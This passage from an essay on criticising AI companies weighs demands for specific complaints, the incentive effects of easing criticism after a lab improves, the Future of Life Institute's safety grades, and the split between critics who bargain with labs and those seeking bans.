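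But asking critics to be specific favours some complaints over others. It is much easier to point to a missing test than to put into a checklist the objection that a company shouldn't be building superintelligence at all. Critics who follow every rule could end up improving the documentation of a project that ought to stop. The rules work for judging particular failures, but people who object to the whole project shouldn't feel bound by them.

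### Critics whom nothing satisfies

If critics attack a lab equally hard whatever it does, they give it no reason to improve. Suppose criticism costs a lab 20 and a better audit would cost it 5. If criticism still costs 20 after the audit, the lab saves 5 by skipping the audit. If critics ease off after the audit and the cost of criticism falls to 12, the lab saves 8 by spending 5, a net gain of 3.

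The LessWrong author avoids this mistake by naming conditions for softening criticism. But the author thought it very unlikely that any leading lab would meet the first two, and a lab that shares this view may not see them as an offer. The conditions with a better chance of being met are more likely to change what labs do.

Critics can acknowledge a company's progress without grading it generously. The Future of Life Institute says it wants its index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and its experts gave no company more than a C+. Meta still rose from sixth place to fourth. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that improvement alongside the poor grades and broken promises.

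Some critics aren't trying to bargain with labs. If they want Congress to ban the most powerful models, a small improvement at one lab may weaken their case. In another forum exchange, an OpenAI employee complained that many critiques of OpenAI and Anthropic rest on naive views of the world. Someone replied that the disagreement was probably about the risk of catastrophe, since a compromise that makes sense if the risk is low is unacceptable if it is high. Rules about tone can't settle that disagreement. But even people who want the labs shut down rely on the labs' disclosures, so they have reason to be harder on a lab that hides a failure than on one that reports it.
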